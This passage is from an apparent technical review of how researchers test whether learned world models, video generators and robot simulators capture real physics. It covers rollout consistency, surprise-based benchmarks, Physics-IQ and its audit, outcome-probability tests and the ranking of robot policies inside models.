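Predicting a circular orbit by hand shows why. In the paper's units, a planet at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1 towards the sun, and the time step is 0.2. Suppose the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it kept moving in a straight line, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions has to compute this correction, which is the force multiplied by a constant.

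For small time steps, subtracting the straight-line prediction from the next position gives the force almost exactly, and this calculation is a weighted sum of positions. A probe could therefore find the force's direction in a network that holds the previous, current and predicted positions together but doesn't represent force separately. Finding the force's strength is better evidence that the network does represent force separately, because strength isn't a weighted sum of positions.

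The Newton-like network was less accurate than the Kepler-like one over long rollouts, so a designer who chose the network with the smallest prediction error would pick the Kepler-like one. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, which affects an estimate from two points more than an ellipse fitted to a hundred points. They speculate that a Newton-like network would perform better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

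They also did not repeat the test that the original transformer failed, learning a force law from a few examples. They simplified the task to one planet, one time step and a sun of fixed mass, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass. Their result does show that a transformer can represent gravitational force if its design encourages it to. It is not yet known whether such a network would use that representation for a new task.

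### Checking rollouts on a cart and pole

Orbits involve no actions, but an agent that plans needs to predict the effects of its actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simulated control tasks. In Pendulum, the agent must swing a pendulum upright and balance it. In CartPole, it must do the same with a pole hanging from a cart. In Reacher, it must move the tip of a two-part arm to a target. Reacher is the easiest to predict, because the arm stays still unless a motor moves it.

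They trained four copies of each network on each task with the true state as input, and four more with camera images. For the test, they recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps with random actions. Each network encoded the start of an episode and then predicted the rest from the recorded actions alone. At each step, the researchers compared the predicted latent state with the one that the encoder computed from the actual observations. Their measure, **latent rollout consistency** (LRC), is an R² for that comparison:

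LRC = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances of the actual latent states from their average)

Both sums run over all the episodes and all the numbers in the latent state. Suppose the latent state has two numbers. The squared distances add up to 8 for the first, which varies more, and 2 for the second. If the squared errors add up to 1 and 4, the LRC is 1 − 5/10, or 50%. A faithful model, which keeps the whole state and predicts it correctly, scores 100% at every step.

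When given the true state, all three networks scored between 95% and 100% for consistency on CartPole over ten steps, or 0.2 seconds. When given images, DreamerV3 scored 63.8%, TD-MPC2 29.6% and LeWorldModel 96.7%. Yet DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards from images across the three tasks, and LeWorldModel could not.

Missing velocity information was one possible cause, because probes recovered positions well from the networks trained on images but velocities less accurately. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore trained new CartPole networks that received the true velocities along with the images. They supplied the velocities only at the start of each rollout, so the network had to predict them from then on.

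TD-MPC2's consistency at ten steps rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, and LeWorldModel's from 96.7% to 99.6%. DreamerV3's fell from 63.8% to 37.9%, possibly because the true velocities entered the part of the model that processes new observations but not the part that makes predictions, which could create a mismatch.

Better consistency did not reliably bring higher rewards, as these CartPole results show.

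| Network and input | LRC at 10 steps | LRC at 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| LeWorldModel, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel, one image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward when given one image and the true velocities as when given the true state, even though its predictions were nearly useless after 30 steps. LeWorldModel's predictions were good at 30 steps, but it failed the task.

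TD-MPC2 plans with short rollouts and uses learned estimates of future reward beyond them, so its rollouts don't need to be accurate after 30 steps. Letcher's group found with other agents that such estimates can themselves contain information about how the environment works. LeWorldModel learns without rewards and can plan only with its rollouts. Swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps, which last 0.6 seconds.

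A low consistency score doesn't prove that a network has learned the wrong dynamics. In a separate experiment with no learned network, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned with the exact CartPole simulator but added noise to the encoder. LRC collapsed because the rollouts magnified the small initial errors, although the reward could stay high.

### Scrambling the state without losing information

Even when images contain the same information as the true state, they encode it differently. The pole's angle affects many pixels at once, and their values don't change in proportion to the angle. To study this difficulty separately from the problem of missing information, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled CartPole's true state in a way that could be exactly undone.

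For example, replacing 3 and 5 with their sum and difference gives 8 and −2. Multiplying any negative number by 0.2 then gives 8 and −0.4. No information is lost, since anyone who knows the steps can multiply −0.4 by 5 and work back to 3 and 5. But the relationship between the original and new numbers now bends at zero. The researchers used up to three layers of mixing, with a bend between each layer and the next.

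LeWorldModel solved the task when given the true state or the state after one layer of mixing, which is linear. With two or three layers it failed, although its input still determined the state exactly. Both its consistency and its reward fell as the number of layers increased. The network therefore had trouble both with missing velocities and with turning an awkward description of the state into one that it could predict.

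Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the systems they studied solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. That conclusion fits the networks trained on images better than it fits LeWorldModel with the true state, which reached 99.9% consistency at 30 steps and a reward of 757. When discussing their limitations, they more cautiously call the results counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, not evidence that all such models fail in this way. A few counterexamples are enough to refute that assumption, even if they come from tasks as simple as these.

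### Training on longer rollouts

LeWorldModel's training objective checks predictions only one step ahead, so it does little to correct errors that matter later. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) trained much smaller networks on rollouts of 10 to 40 steps and had the predictor estimate how fast the latent state was changing instead of the next latent state. Averaged over the same three tasks, LRC after one second was 96% to 98%, compared with 37% to 51% for similar networks without these changes.

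One version of world2vec scored 0% on CartPole from images after training on single steps and 95% after training on 40-step rollouts. The better of the two versions earned 826 out of 1,000 on Pendulum and 895 on Reacher, without learning from rewards. Consistent rollouts therefore seem to help when an agent has nothing else to plan with.

CartPole from images remained unsolved, with a reward of 232. Part of the reason may be that a network's predictions can be consistent even when its internal state leaves out much of the information that matters. In a version that used LeWorldModel's method of preventing collapse, LRC on CartPole was 89%, but probes recovered the true state with an R² of only 0.39. The other version kept more of the state, with an R² of 0.80, but still failed the task.

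In a similar scrambling test on CartPole, both versions succeeded even with five layers of mixing, and their rewards fell only from about 850 to 700. The earlier failures were therefore avoidable in networks that predict latent states. Both studies come from the same research group, however, so independent tests would make the improvement more convincing.

Schmidt and colleagues also tried to recover readable equations. They replaced the predictor with a weighted sum of simple terms, such as products of the latent numbers, and trained it on scrambled observations of 71 chaotic systems. For one system, they used the true states to convert the latent numbers into the original coordinates, then showed the recovered equations beside the true ones. Surprisingly, random disturbances helped the networks recover the state. As the disturbances increased from zero to the highest level, the median R²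 between the true state and a weighted sum of the latent numbers rose from about 0.7 to 0.97. The disturbances push the system in every direction, which gives the encoder more varied data.

### Nudging the pendulum

A consistent rollout could still come from a network that has memorised typical movements. *Recovered or Memorized?* (Francisco, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares TD-MPC2 on Pendulum with a program that looks up the most similar recorded state and copies what happened next. It scores how closely each predicted path follows the true one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for doing no better than assuming that nothing moves. Over ten steps, TD-MPC2 in its standard configuration scored 0.58 and the lookup program 0.28. TD-MPC2 was significantly better than the lookup program in six of the seven configurations tested. Over 25 steps, none of the seven was significantly better than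 assuming no movement.

The ten-step result is evidence against pure memorisation, but the score is lenient. It compares the shapes of the paths and largely ignores timing, so a prediction that swings too slowly can still score well. A version of the true simulator with substantially altered gravity, damping and motor strength scored about the same as TD-MPC2.

They then changed TD-MPC2's latent state to represent a nudge to the pendulum, and compared the predicted effect with the effect of the same nudge in the simulator. A model that predicted no effect would have a relative error of 1. After ten steps, the average relative error was 1.61 in the standard configuration and above 1 in all seven configurations, so on average the predictions were worse than assuming the nudge had no effect.

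The comparison required a weighted sum to translate latent states into observations, and the researchers altered only part of the latent state, so TD-MPC2 might store the relevant physics in a form this method misses. The tests also used pendulum speeds beyond those in the training data, so some of the error may come from the same difficulty with unfamiliar speeds that Kang's group found in video generators.

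## Tests of video models against real physics

To test most networks trained on ordinary video, researchers use events whose outcomes, or at least whose odds, they know. They can't check these networks against an exact state, as they can in a simulation, because nobody has recorded the masses and velocities of the objects in millions of clips.

### Measuring surprise

Developmental psychologists study what babies expect by showing them two scenes that differ in a single event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both scenes but comes out the other side only in the first. If babies look longer at the second scene, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to go on existing. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied this violation-of-expectation method to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural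 videos*.

V-JEPA encodes the first few frames of a clip and predicts the latent state of the frames that follow. The encoder then computes the latent state of the actual frames, and the distance between the predicted and actual states is the network's "surprise". The researchers average this distance over the clip. Given a pair of clips, one physically possible and one impossible, the network is correct if the impossible clip has the higher average, so guessing would score 50%.

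| Benchmark | Clips | Physical rules tested | V-JEPA's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | about 360, simulated | objects don't vanish, change shape or jump | 98% |
| GRASP | about 4,000, simulated | ten properties, including gravity, support and collision | 66% |
| InfLevel-lab | about 4,000, filmed | object permanence, gravity and solidity | 62% |

V-JEPA had not trained on any of these clips. However, its near-perfect score comes from the smallest benchmark, and it did worst on the only benchmark that uses real footage.

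Some pairs contain visual giveaways unrelated to physics. Untrained networks, for example, scored 58% on GRASP's clips about support. Garrido and colleagues therefore compared every system with untrained networks, and V-JEPA was the only one that did significantly better on all three benchmarks. VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in hidden pixels, was only marginally better than the untrained networks. Two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were also only marginally better. They had to state in words which clip was impossible, and Gemini did not choose a clip in 10–15% of cases, which the researchers counted as errors.

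The test depends heavily on comparing matched pairs of clips. For the IntPhys clips about object permanence, V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.560 for possible clips and only 0.008 higher for their impossible counterparts. The possible clips differed from one another by about twice that amount, because some scenes are harder to predict than others. Comparing two otherwise identical clips cancels out this difference in difficulty. To judge clips one at a time, Garrido and colleagues had to use the highest surprise in each clip instead of the average.

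V-JEPA's results also varied between physical rules. A slightly smaller version scored 98% on support and 75% on gravity in GRASP, but it was not significantly better than untrained networks on collisions, solidity or constant colour. In InfLevel-lab, the pairs about gravity and solidity make sense only to a viewer who has seen an earlier clip that introduces the objects. V-JEPA processes three or four seconds of video at a time, so it may have failed on those pairs because its memory is short.

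The scores are also best cases, because the researchers chose the number of past frames that worked best for each property. When they used the same number for every property, V-JEPA's scores fell but stayed above chance.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in a learned latent space is enough to acquire an understanding of intuitive physics, without any built-in knowledge of objects. Their experiments support part of this. A model trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored over 70% on every IntPhys property, and hiding random patches instead of large blocks during training lowered the score by only about five points. But V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 were trained on different sets of videos, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of predicting latent states.

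Models have done worse on harder tests. In 2025 Florian Bordes and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, released IntPhys 2, which uses more complex simulated scenes. They reported that most models performed near chance, while people were almost always right. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* now lists model and human scores on this benchmark and two others. One of the others, MVPBench, pairs nearly identical clips that have opposite answers to the same question, which makes superficial visual cues less useful.

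### Locating physics inside the network

A network can contain information that its surprise score doesn't reflect. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for physical information in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 by fitting probes to every layer of their encoders (*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*).

First, the researchers trained weighted-sum probes to separate possible from impossible IntPhys clips. In V-JEPA 2's early layers, the probes did little better than guessing. About a third of the way through, their accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95%, then declined towards the final layers. The researchers call the layers around this jump the Physics Emergence Zone. The largest VideoMAEv2 encoder showed a similar jump, although VideoMAEv2 had barely beaten untrained networks in the surprise test. A low score on the surprise test is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the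 relevant information.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports a comparable result on IntPhys 2. With a probe that could combine information across frames, V-JEPA 2 scored 78.4% and VideoMAE, an earlier pixel-predicting network, scored 76.5%. Shuffling the frames lowered both scores by 23.5 points, so the probes relied on the order of events. All the published scores are multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the test set was small and that the two networks may have differed by only one item.

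Joseph and colleagues also simulated a rolling ball whose speed, acceleration and direction they knew. Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but direction reliably only from the Physics Emergence Zone onwards. Acceleration was available as early as velocity, so the encoders don't seem to find velocity first and then measure how it changes, as a textbook calculation would.

A physics engine, the software that simulates motion in video games, stores an object's direction once and uses it for every later calculation. To test whether the encoders do something similar, Joseph and colleagues compared the parts of the internal state that the two sets of probes used. Only 7–13% of the part used to judge whether a clip was possible overlapped with the part used to read direction, about what chance would produce. They conclude that the encoders represent physics separately for each task.

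The lack of overlap between the reversal and direction probes is weaker evidence than it seems. A ball that suddenly reverses may have been moving left or right, so there is no reason to expect a probe that detects reversals to resemble one that detects direction. The encoder could still compute reversals from direction in a way that comparing weighted sums would miss.

The interventions are more informative. Joseph and colleagues stopped the attention heads in the Physics Emergence Zone from using nearby patches of the video, nearby frames or both. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between patches.

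| Change to the encoder | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Classifying photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby frames blocked | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Smaller neighbourhood blocked in space and time | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Both changes damaged the encoder's handling of motion much more than its ability to classify photographs, so local attention matters for motion. One change reduced the possible-or-impossible judgement almost to chance but left direction largely readable. The other almost erased direction but did less harm to the judgement. The two abilities may rely on some of the same mechanisms, as the researchers argue, but not in the same way.

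They then tried to make the internal state represent a different direction of motion. Changing it along one probe's axis had almost no effect. The average error was more than 80 degrees, compared with 90 for a random direction. Changing it along all the dozens of axes they had found reduced the error to less than half a degree. Direction is therefore spread widely across the internal state, so a designer couldn't control it by adjusting one number.

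However, Joseph and colleagues measured success by what a probe read from the altered state, whereas the Othello-GPT experiment showed that altering the network's representation of the board changed its predicted moves. Joseph and colleagues studied only V-JEPA 2's encoder, so their experiment doesn't establish that the model's predictor would predict that the ball travels in the new direction.

### Continuing a filmed experiment

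Video generators, unlike V-JEPA, output their predictions as video, which can be compared with real footage. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 experiments for Physics-IQ, the benchmark presented in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* In one experiment, a row of dominoes falls towards a rubber duck standing in the middle of the row. In others, a kettlebell or a piece of paper drops onto a pillow. The researchers filmed each experiment twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second clips. A generator receives the first three seconds of a clip, or only the last frame of that segment if it can't accept video, usually with a text description. It must then generate the remaining five seconds.

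The researchers mark every pixel that changes from frame to frame and compare the marked areas in the real and generated videos. They measure overlap as the area marked in both videos divided by the area marked in either. If movement covers 100 squares of a grid in the real video and 80 in the generated one, with 60 in common, the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. They calculate overlap separately for where movement occurs, where and when it occurs, and where and how much occurs. A fourth measure is the average squared difference in pixel values.

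Real experiments don't repeat exactly, so even a perfect generator couldn't match the footage pixel for pixel. A second take of the same experiment provides a realistic ceiling. In the comparison of where things move, the two real takes overlap by only 0.678 on average. The Physics-IQ score divides each of a generator's overlaps by the overlap between the real takes, so 100% means the generated video is as close to the footage as a second take would be.

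For Runway Gen 3, the overlaps were 0.201, 0.115 and 0.116, and the ceilings were 0.678, 0.535 and 0.577. The three ratios of overlap to ceiling average 0.237. Subtracting Runway's excess pixel error of 0.013 gives 22.4%, close to the published score of 22.8%. Pixel error lowered the scores of the generators in the study by only 0.8 to 2.8 points, so an object that changed colour would barely lower a generator's score.

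The best generator, VideoPoet, scored 29.5% on physics, and OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0%. Motamed and colleagues also measured realism by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asking it to pick out the generated one. Sora's videos were the most realistic by this measure, with Gemini identifying them only 55.6% of the time, compared with 74.8% for Runway's and 77.3% for VideoPoet's.

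Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and the physics score. But with eight entries, only a correlation stronger than about 0.7 would have been significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. Sora's physics score was also low partly because it often cut to a new shot when the prompt asked for a fixed camera, which the score penalises heavily.

Individual videos show more directly that a video can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. The real footage showed a burning match being lowered into a glass of water, but in Runway's version a candle appeared from nowhere and caught fire from the match. Each frame looked convincing, but the sequence was physically impossible. Other videos were more successful, such as VideoPoet's continuation of paint smearing on glass.

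### Newer scores and an audit

Scores have risen since then, especially for generators that can accept video. In November 2025, the highest score on the project page for Google DeepMind's *Physics-IQ* benchmark was 62.6%, achieved by a system that generates several continuations with a model called Magi-1 and uses V-JEPA 2 to choose among them. Magi-1 alone scored 56.0% when given three seconds of video, but only 30.2% when given a single frame, which, as with the filmed cart, doesn't show velocity.

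Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) then audited the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified*, with two of the benchmark's creators as advisers. Of the 198 videos used for scoring, 69 had unclear or incorrect text prompts. In one experiment, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck, but the prompt didn't mention how fast the ball was moving or that it would hit the duck, so a generated video in which the ball stopped would not be good evidence of bad physics. In 59 videos, some of the recorded movement was unrelated to the experiment.

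The researchers rewrote the prompts, removed the irrelevant movement and compared each video with its own ceiling instead of an average one. They also gave pixel error the same weight as the other measures. They tested six generators, each given one frame and a prompt.

| Generator | Original evaluation | Verified evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
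| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. The ranking therefore depends on details of the method, but all six generators are far below the ceiling under either evaluation.

Sora 2's score in this table comes from videos generated in April 2026. It had scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, soon after its release, with the original prompts and evaluation, but its score had fallen to 13.5 by December. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the drop but did not establish its cause. Sora 2 probably didn't lose physical knowledge. Its pixel error rose about eightfold, and prompts that described a fixed camera in more detail reduced unwanted camera movement and doubled its score. A change in how the service handles prompts could cause a similar drop.

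Physics-IQ also scores generators against the filmed outcome. The two takes allow for some natural variation, but a generator can still lose points for a different outcome that is just as possible.

WorldModelBench, a benchmark presented at NeurIPS 2025, avoids this problem by relying on judgements of the videos. People labelled whether each generated video followed its instructions and whether it broke physical laws, for example by letting an object grow or shrink. The researchers then used these labels to train a model that judges new videos. This approach accepts any outcome that looks lawful and works for scenes that nobody has filmed. But Rädsch and colleagues point out that in benchmarks of this type, a verdict that something is wrong doesn't necessarily show where the error is or how large it is. A judge would probably notice a ball passing through a table, but might miss one that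 falls 20% too slowly.

### Whether surprise and continuation tests measure the same thing

Garrido and colleagues conclude from V-JEPA's results that it understands intuitive physics. Motamed and colleagues conclude that current generators lack a deep understanding of physics, but are optimistic that larger models could acquire one. These claims concern different systems, since V-JEPA produces no video and the generators in the Physics-IQ study were not given the surprise test. They also rest on tests with very different demands.

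Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and should reappear after one second, but a model predicts it will reappear after 1.4 seconds. If the ball reappears on time, the prediction is badly wrong for 0.4 seconds. If it never reappears, the prediction is wrong from 1.4 seconds until the clip ends. As long as the clip is long enough, surprise is higher for the impossible version, and the model passes.

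Suppose a generator makes the same mistake, and its ball follows the correct path 0.4 seconds late. If the ball takes 0.2 seconds to travel its own width, the generated ball never overlaps the real one at any moment. The overlap for where and when things move would be zero, even though the overlap for where they move could be nearly perfect.

Surprise tests and continuation tests measure different things. A surprise test measures whether a model's predictions fit a physically possible event better than an impossible one, and rough predictions can be enough to pass. A continuation test requires accurate positions and timing. The model must also draw the scene properly, keep the camera still and follow the prompt, so it can score low for reasons other than poor physics.

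The results also conflict less than the claims do. V-JEPA did well on tests where objects vanished or changed shape, but was close to chance on collisions and solidity. Many Physics-IQ experiments involve collisions, such as falling dominoes, so a model with V-JEPA's strengths and weaknesses would probably do badly on those even if it could render images perfectly.

The tests do have something in common, though. Using V-JEPA 2 to choose among Magi-1's continuations raised the Physics-IQ score by 6.6 points with video input and 6.7 points with a single frame, so V-JEPA 2 must contain some information about which continuations are closer to reality. That information might be about physics, but V-JEPA 2 could also be rejecting videos in which the camera moves or new objects appear.

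Passing a surprise test is good evidence that a model has learned the regularities tested, such as the persistence of objects, but poor evidence that it could predict where a domino will land. When a generator fails a continuation test, that is good evidence that its videos can't replace the real experiment, but only weak evidence that it has learned no physics.

### A coin that always lands heads

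Some errors in a video generator appear only when someone generates many videos and counts the outcomes. Suppose a generator receives a picture of a hand holding a coin and a prompt to toss it, and every video it produces is physically plausible but ends with heads. Anyone who judges the videos one by one will accept them all. A surprise test won't reveal the error either, because neither heads nor tails breaks a physical rule.

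This matters for planning. The delivery robot described earlier reaches the top of the ramp 70% of the time. A model that always showed it succeeding would produce realistic videos but would leave out the 30% chance of sliding back down.

*PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 generators in this way. Each generator produced 50 videos for each of 50 scenarios, using a starting image and a prompt, and Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled how each video ended. In 25 scenarios, such as tossing a coin or spinning a wheel, the correct probabilities can be calculated or inferred from symmetry. In the other 25, such as flipping a bottle, the researchers could list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, so they counted how many of those outcomes appeared.

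The error in the probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences between the generated and correct percentages. For a fair coin, a generator that produces 70% heads has an error of (20 + 20)/2 = 20, and one that always produces heads has an error of 50.

Some videos had no readable outcome, for example because the coin never landed, so a scenario counted only if at least 20 of its 50 videos had one. These are the results for five of the generators.

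| Generator | Error in probabilities | Scenarios that counted | Possible outcomes shown | Scenarios that counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super | 20.5 | 80% | 55.2% | 92% |
| LTX-2.3 | 30.1 | 24% | 71.7% | 72% |
| Seedance 2 | 30.5 | 100% | 50.9% | 84% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 35.4 | 88% | 41.8% | 100% |
| HappyHorse | 43.1 | 92% | 47.1% | 100% |

Cosmos 3 Super had the lowest error of the 11 generators, and LTX-2.3 showed the largest share of possible outcomes. But LTX-2.3 often produced unreadable videos, so its averages cover fewer scenarios. No generator combined accurate probabilities, a wide range of outcomes and reliably readable videos.

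Even a perfect generator would show some error by chance, since 50 tosses of a fair coin rarely produce exactly 25 heads. Pu and colleagues simulated such a generator and found that its average error would stay below 9.22 in 99% of cases. The 11 generators averaged 31.2.

Labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain the difference. Gemini agreed with a panel of people on 81.3% of the videos for which both gave a clear answer. Random mistakes would make a generator that always produced heads look slightly fairer than it was. Only mistakes that consistently favoured one outcome could make a fair generator look biased.

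PAWBench's count of possible outcomes is harder to interpret because even a perfect generator might score below 100%. If one outcome has a 1% chance, 50 real attempts would miss it about 60% of the time. Nobody can calculate a perfect generator's expected score without knowing the true probabilities, and PAWBench has no ceiling for this count comparable to the one Physics-IQ bases on real footage.

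Pu and colleagues also changed the starting images to see whether the outcomes changed as they should. A pencil standing upright should fall left or right equally often, while one that already leans left should always fall left. The generators responded to these changes too weakly or in the wrong direction. But the distribution of outcomes did shift when the researchers added irrelevant text to a picture of a Galton board, in which balls bounce down through rows of pegs.

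One possible cause is training data that show some outcomes more often than others, like the robot recordings with most of the failures deleted. Pu and colleagues tested this by retraining Wan 2.2 on videos of falling pencils. They made five versions, with the share of pencils falling left ranging from 0% to 100%.

Increasing the share of training pencils that fell left made pencils fall left more often in the generated videos, whether they started upright or leaning. When 80% of the training pencils fell left, the leaning pencil always fell left, as it should, but the upright one also fell left 98% of the time. When only 20% fell left, the upright pencil came closer to the correct balance, but the leaning one fell left only half the time. None of the five versions produced the correct probabilities for both pencils.

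## Tests against robots, vehicles and weather

A predicted video of a robot picking up a peach can obey every physical law even if the real robot, making the same movements, would have missed. Researchers can detect this kind of error only by comparing the prediction with what a real robot did.

### Replaying a robot's commands

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven models this way. In the main test, each model receives the first camera image from a real recording and all the commands a human operator then sent to the robot. It generates the rest of the video by rollout, without seeing another real frame. The recordings last about two minutes and show repeated attempts to pick up fruit, hang up towels, pour water, or open and close drawers. About 40% of the attempts fail, so a model that always shows success will often be wrong.

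The robot tests included five of the models. For the AgiBot G2 robot, the researchers first fine-tuned all five on 30 hours of recordings of the same robot doing the same tasks.

One score, *physical correctness*, uses a list of true statements about how each attempt ended. A language model checks the generated frame against these statements. Suppose the gripper misses an orange, and the statements are that the orange is on the table, the banana is on the table and the apple is on the white plate. A world model that shows the gripper holding the orange still gets two of the three right, so it scores 67 out of 100 despite getting the only important event wrong.

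Another score, *spatial alignment*, measures how closely the positions of the arm and objects match their real positions throughout the video. It combines the distance between matching visual features in the real and generated frames with the confidence of each match, so a score of 90 doesn't correspond to a specific error in centimetres.

| Model | Physical correctness, first 30 s | Physical correctness, whole recording | Spatial alignment, first 30 s | Spatial alignment, whole recording |
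|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |

The models placed the arm much more accurately than the objects it handled. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 had an alignment score of 89.4 for the arm but only 45.4 for the objects. IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1, and every other model had a similar gap. This makes sense because the commands largely determine where the arm goes, while an object moves only if the gripper makes the right contact with it, and the commands don't include the object's weight or how slippery it is. In one prediction, the arm followed the real movement well, but a drawer that the real robot had closed was still open.

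Predictions also got worse over time. The overall score averages physical correctness, alignment and visual accuracy around the arm and objects. It fell from 54.0 to 26.6 for Cosmos 3 and from 73.9 to 63.3 for GE-Sim 2.0. Cosmos 3 ranked second of the five models over 30 seconds but narrowly last over the whole recording, so a model's rank in a short test can be a poor guide to its rank in a long one.

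The whole-recording scores include the first 30 seconds, so they understate how bad the later predictions are. Cosmos 3's alignment score was 67.4 for the first 30 seconds and 25.3 for the whole recording. If every frame counts equally, it averaged only about 11 over the last 90 seconds. By the same calculation, GE-Sim 2.0 averaged about 71.

GE-Sim 2.0 had an advantage because its developers had pretrained it on data from an earlier robot in the same family. On a different robot, YAM, its lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8. Some WorldOracle researchers also worked on GE-Sim 2.0, although others worked on DreamDojo, which did much worse.

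Some of the models' errors showed a robot succeeding when it should have failed. In one example from Duan and colleagues, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit but the generated one picks it up. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a case where the instruction stated that a humanoid robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the generated robot lifted it cleanly. *MiraBench* attributes such errors to training data in which most attempts succeed. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require retraining the same model on more failures.

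### Ranking robot policies inside a model

Optimistic errors matter when engineers use a world model to test a **policy**, the program that chooses a robot's actions from its camera images. Testing policies on hardware is slow because people have to supervise the robot and reset the scene after each attempt. A world model can stand in for the robot. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next image, the policy responds to that image, and the cycle repeats. A person or a language model then judges whether the robot in the generated images completed the task.

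Evaluating policies this way can save a lot of work. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that evaluating eight policies took 100 hours of computing on H100 chips and produced a ranking that closely matched a leaderboard based on real robots. Simulated tests also carry no physical risk. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues used a video model to look for unsafe behaviour as well as to rank policies.

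*GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats agreement between simulated and real outcomes as the main test of such an evaluator. The usual measure is the correlation between simulated and real success rates. It equals 1 whenever the rates, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, even if the simulated rates differ from the real ones. For example, if three policies have real success rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, and the model estimates 60%, 75% and 90%, the correlation is perfect even though the estimate for the worst policy is three times its real rate.

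World models used to evaluate robot policies have shown this kind of bias. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong positive correlations between scores in the model and in reality on four tasks, but the model's scores were slightly higher. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks easier than they really were. This bias may not matter to an engineer who only wants to pick the better of two policies, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to use.

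Several studies report high correlations with real-robot results. *WorldEval* (2025) describes its correlation as strong. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies in 90 matched sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983 for its model, HF-WM. With only six policies, a conventional 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.85 to nearly 1, which is still strong.

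However, HF-WM received the actions that each policy had taken in the real session, so the policies never had to respond to its generated images. This makes the test easier. A robot that misses a cup will often try again, so the recorded actions can reveal that the first grasp failed. Replaying them also doesn't save any robot time, because the policy has to run on the robot first.

*Physical Canvas* (2026) tested three policies inside its model on four tasks. The average correlation between success in the model and real success was 0.602, and it rose to 0.885 when training also included supervision on the physical state. The improvement was largest for handling test tubes and blocks. There was almost no improvement for a Rubik's Cube, because the correlation was already nearly as high as possible. This supervision therefore seems to help most where images alone give poor results.

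### Conflicting correlations

Other results are much less encouraging. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies inside seven world models. Its main comparison was with RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator, instead of a real robot. A simulator can't establish how well the models match reality, but it can repeat every test from the same starting scene, which shows how much agreement random variation allows. The success rates from two RoboTwin runs had a correlation of 0.942. The correlation between each world model's success rates and RoboTwin's ranged from −0.307 to 0.597.

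*BWM* (2026) had also reported correlations with RoboTwin across five policies, using a benchmark called WorldArena. Three models appear in both studies.

| Model | Correlation in *BWM* | Correlation in *WorldFailBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.986 | 0.173 |
| BWM | 0.978 | 0.039 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 0.483 | −0.083 |

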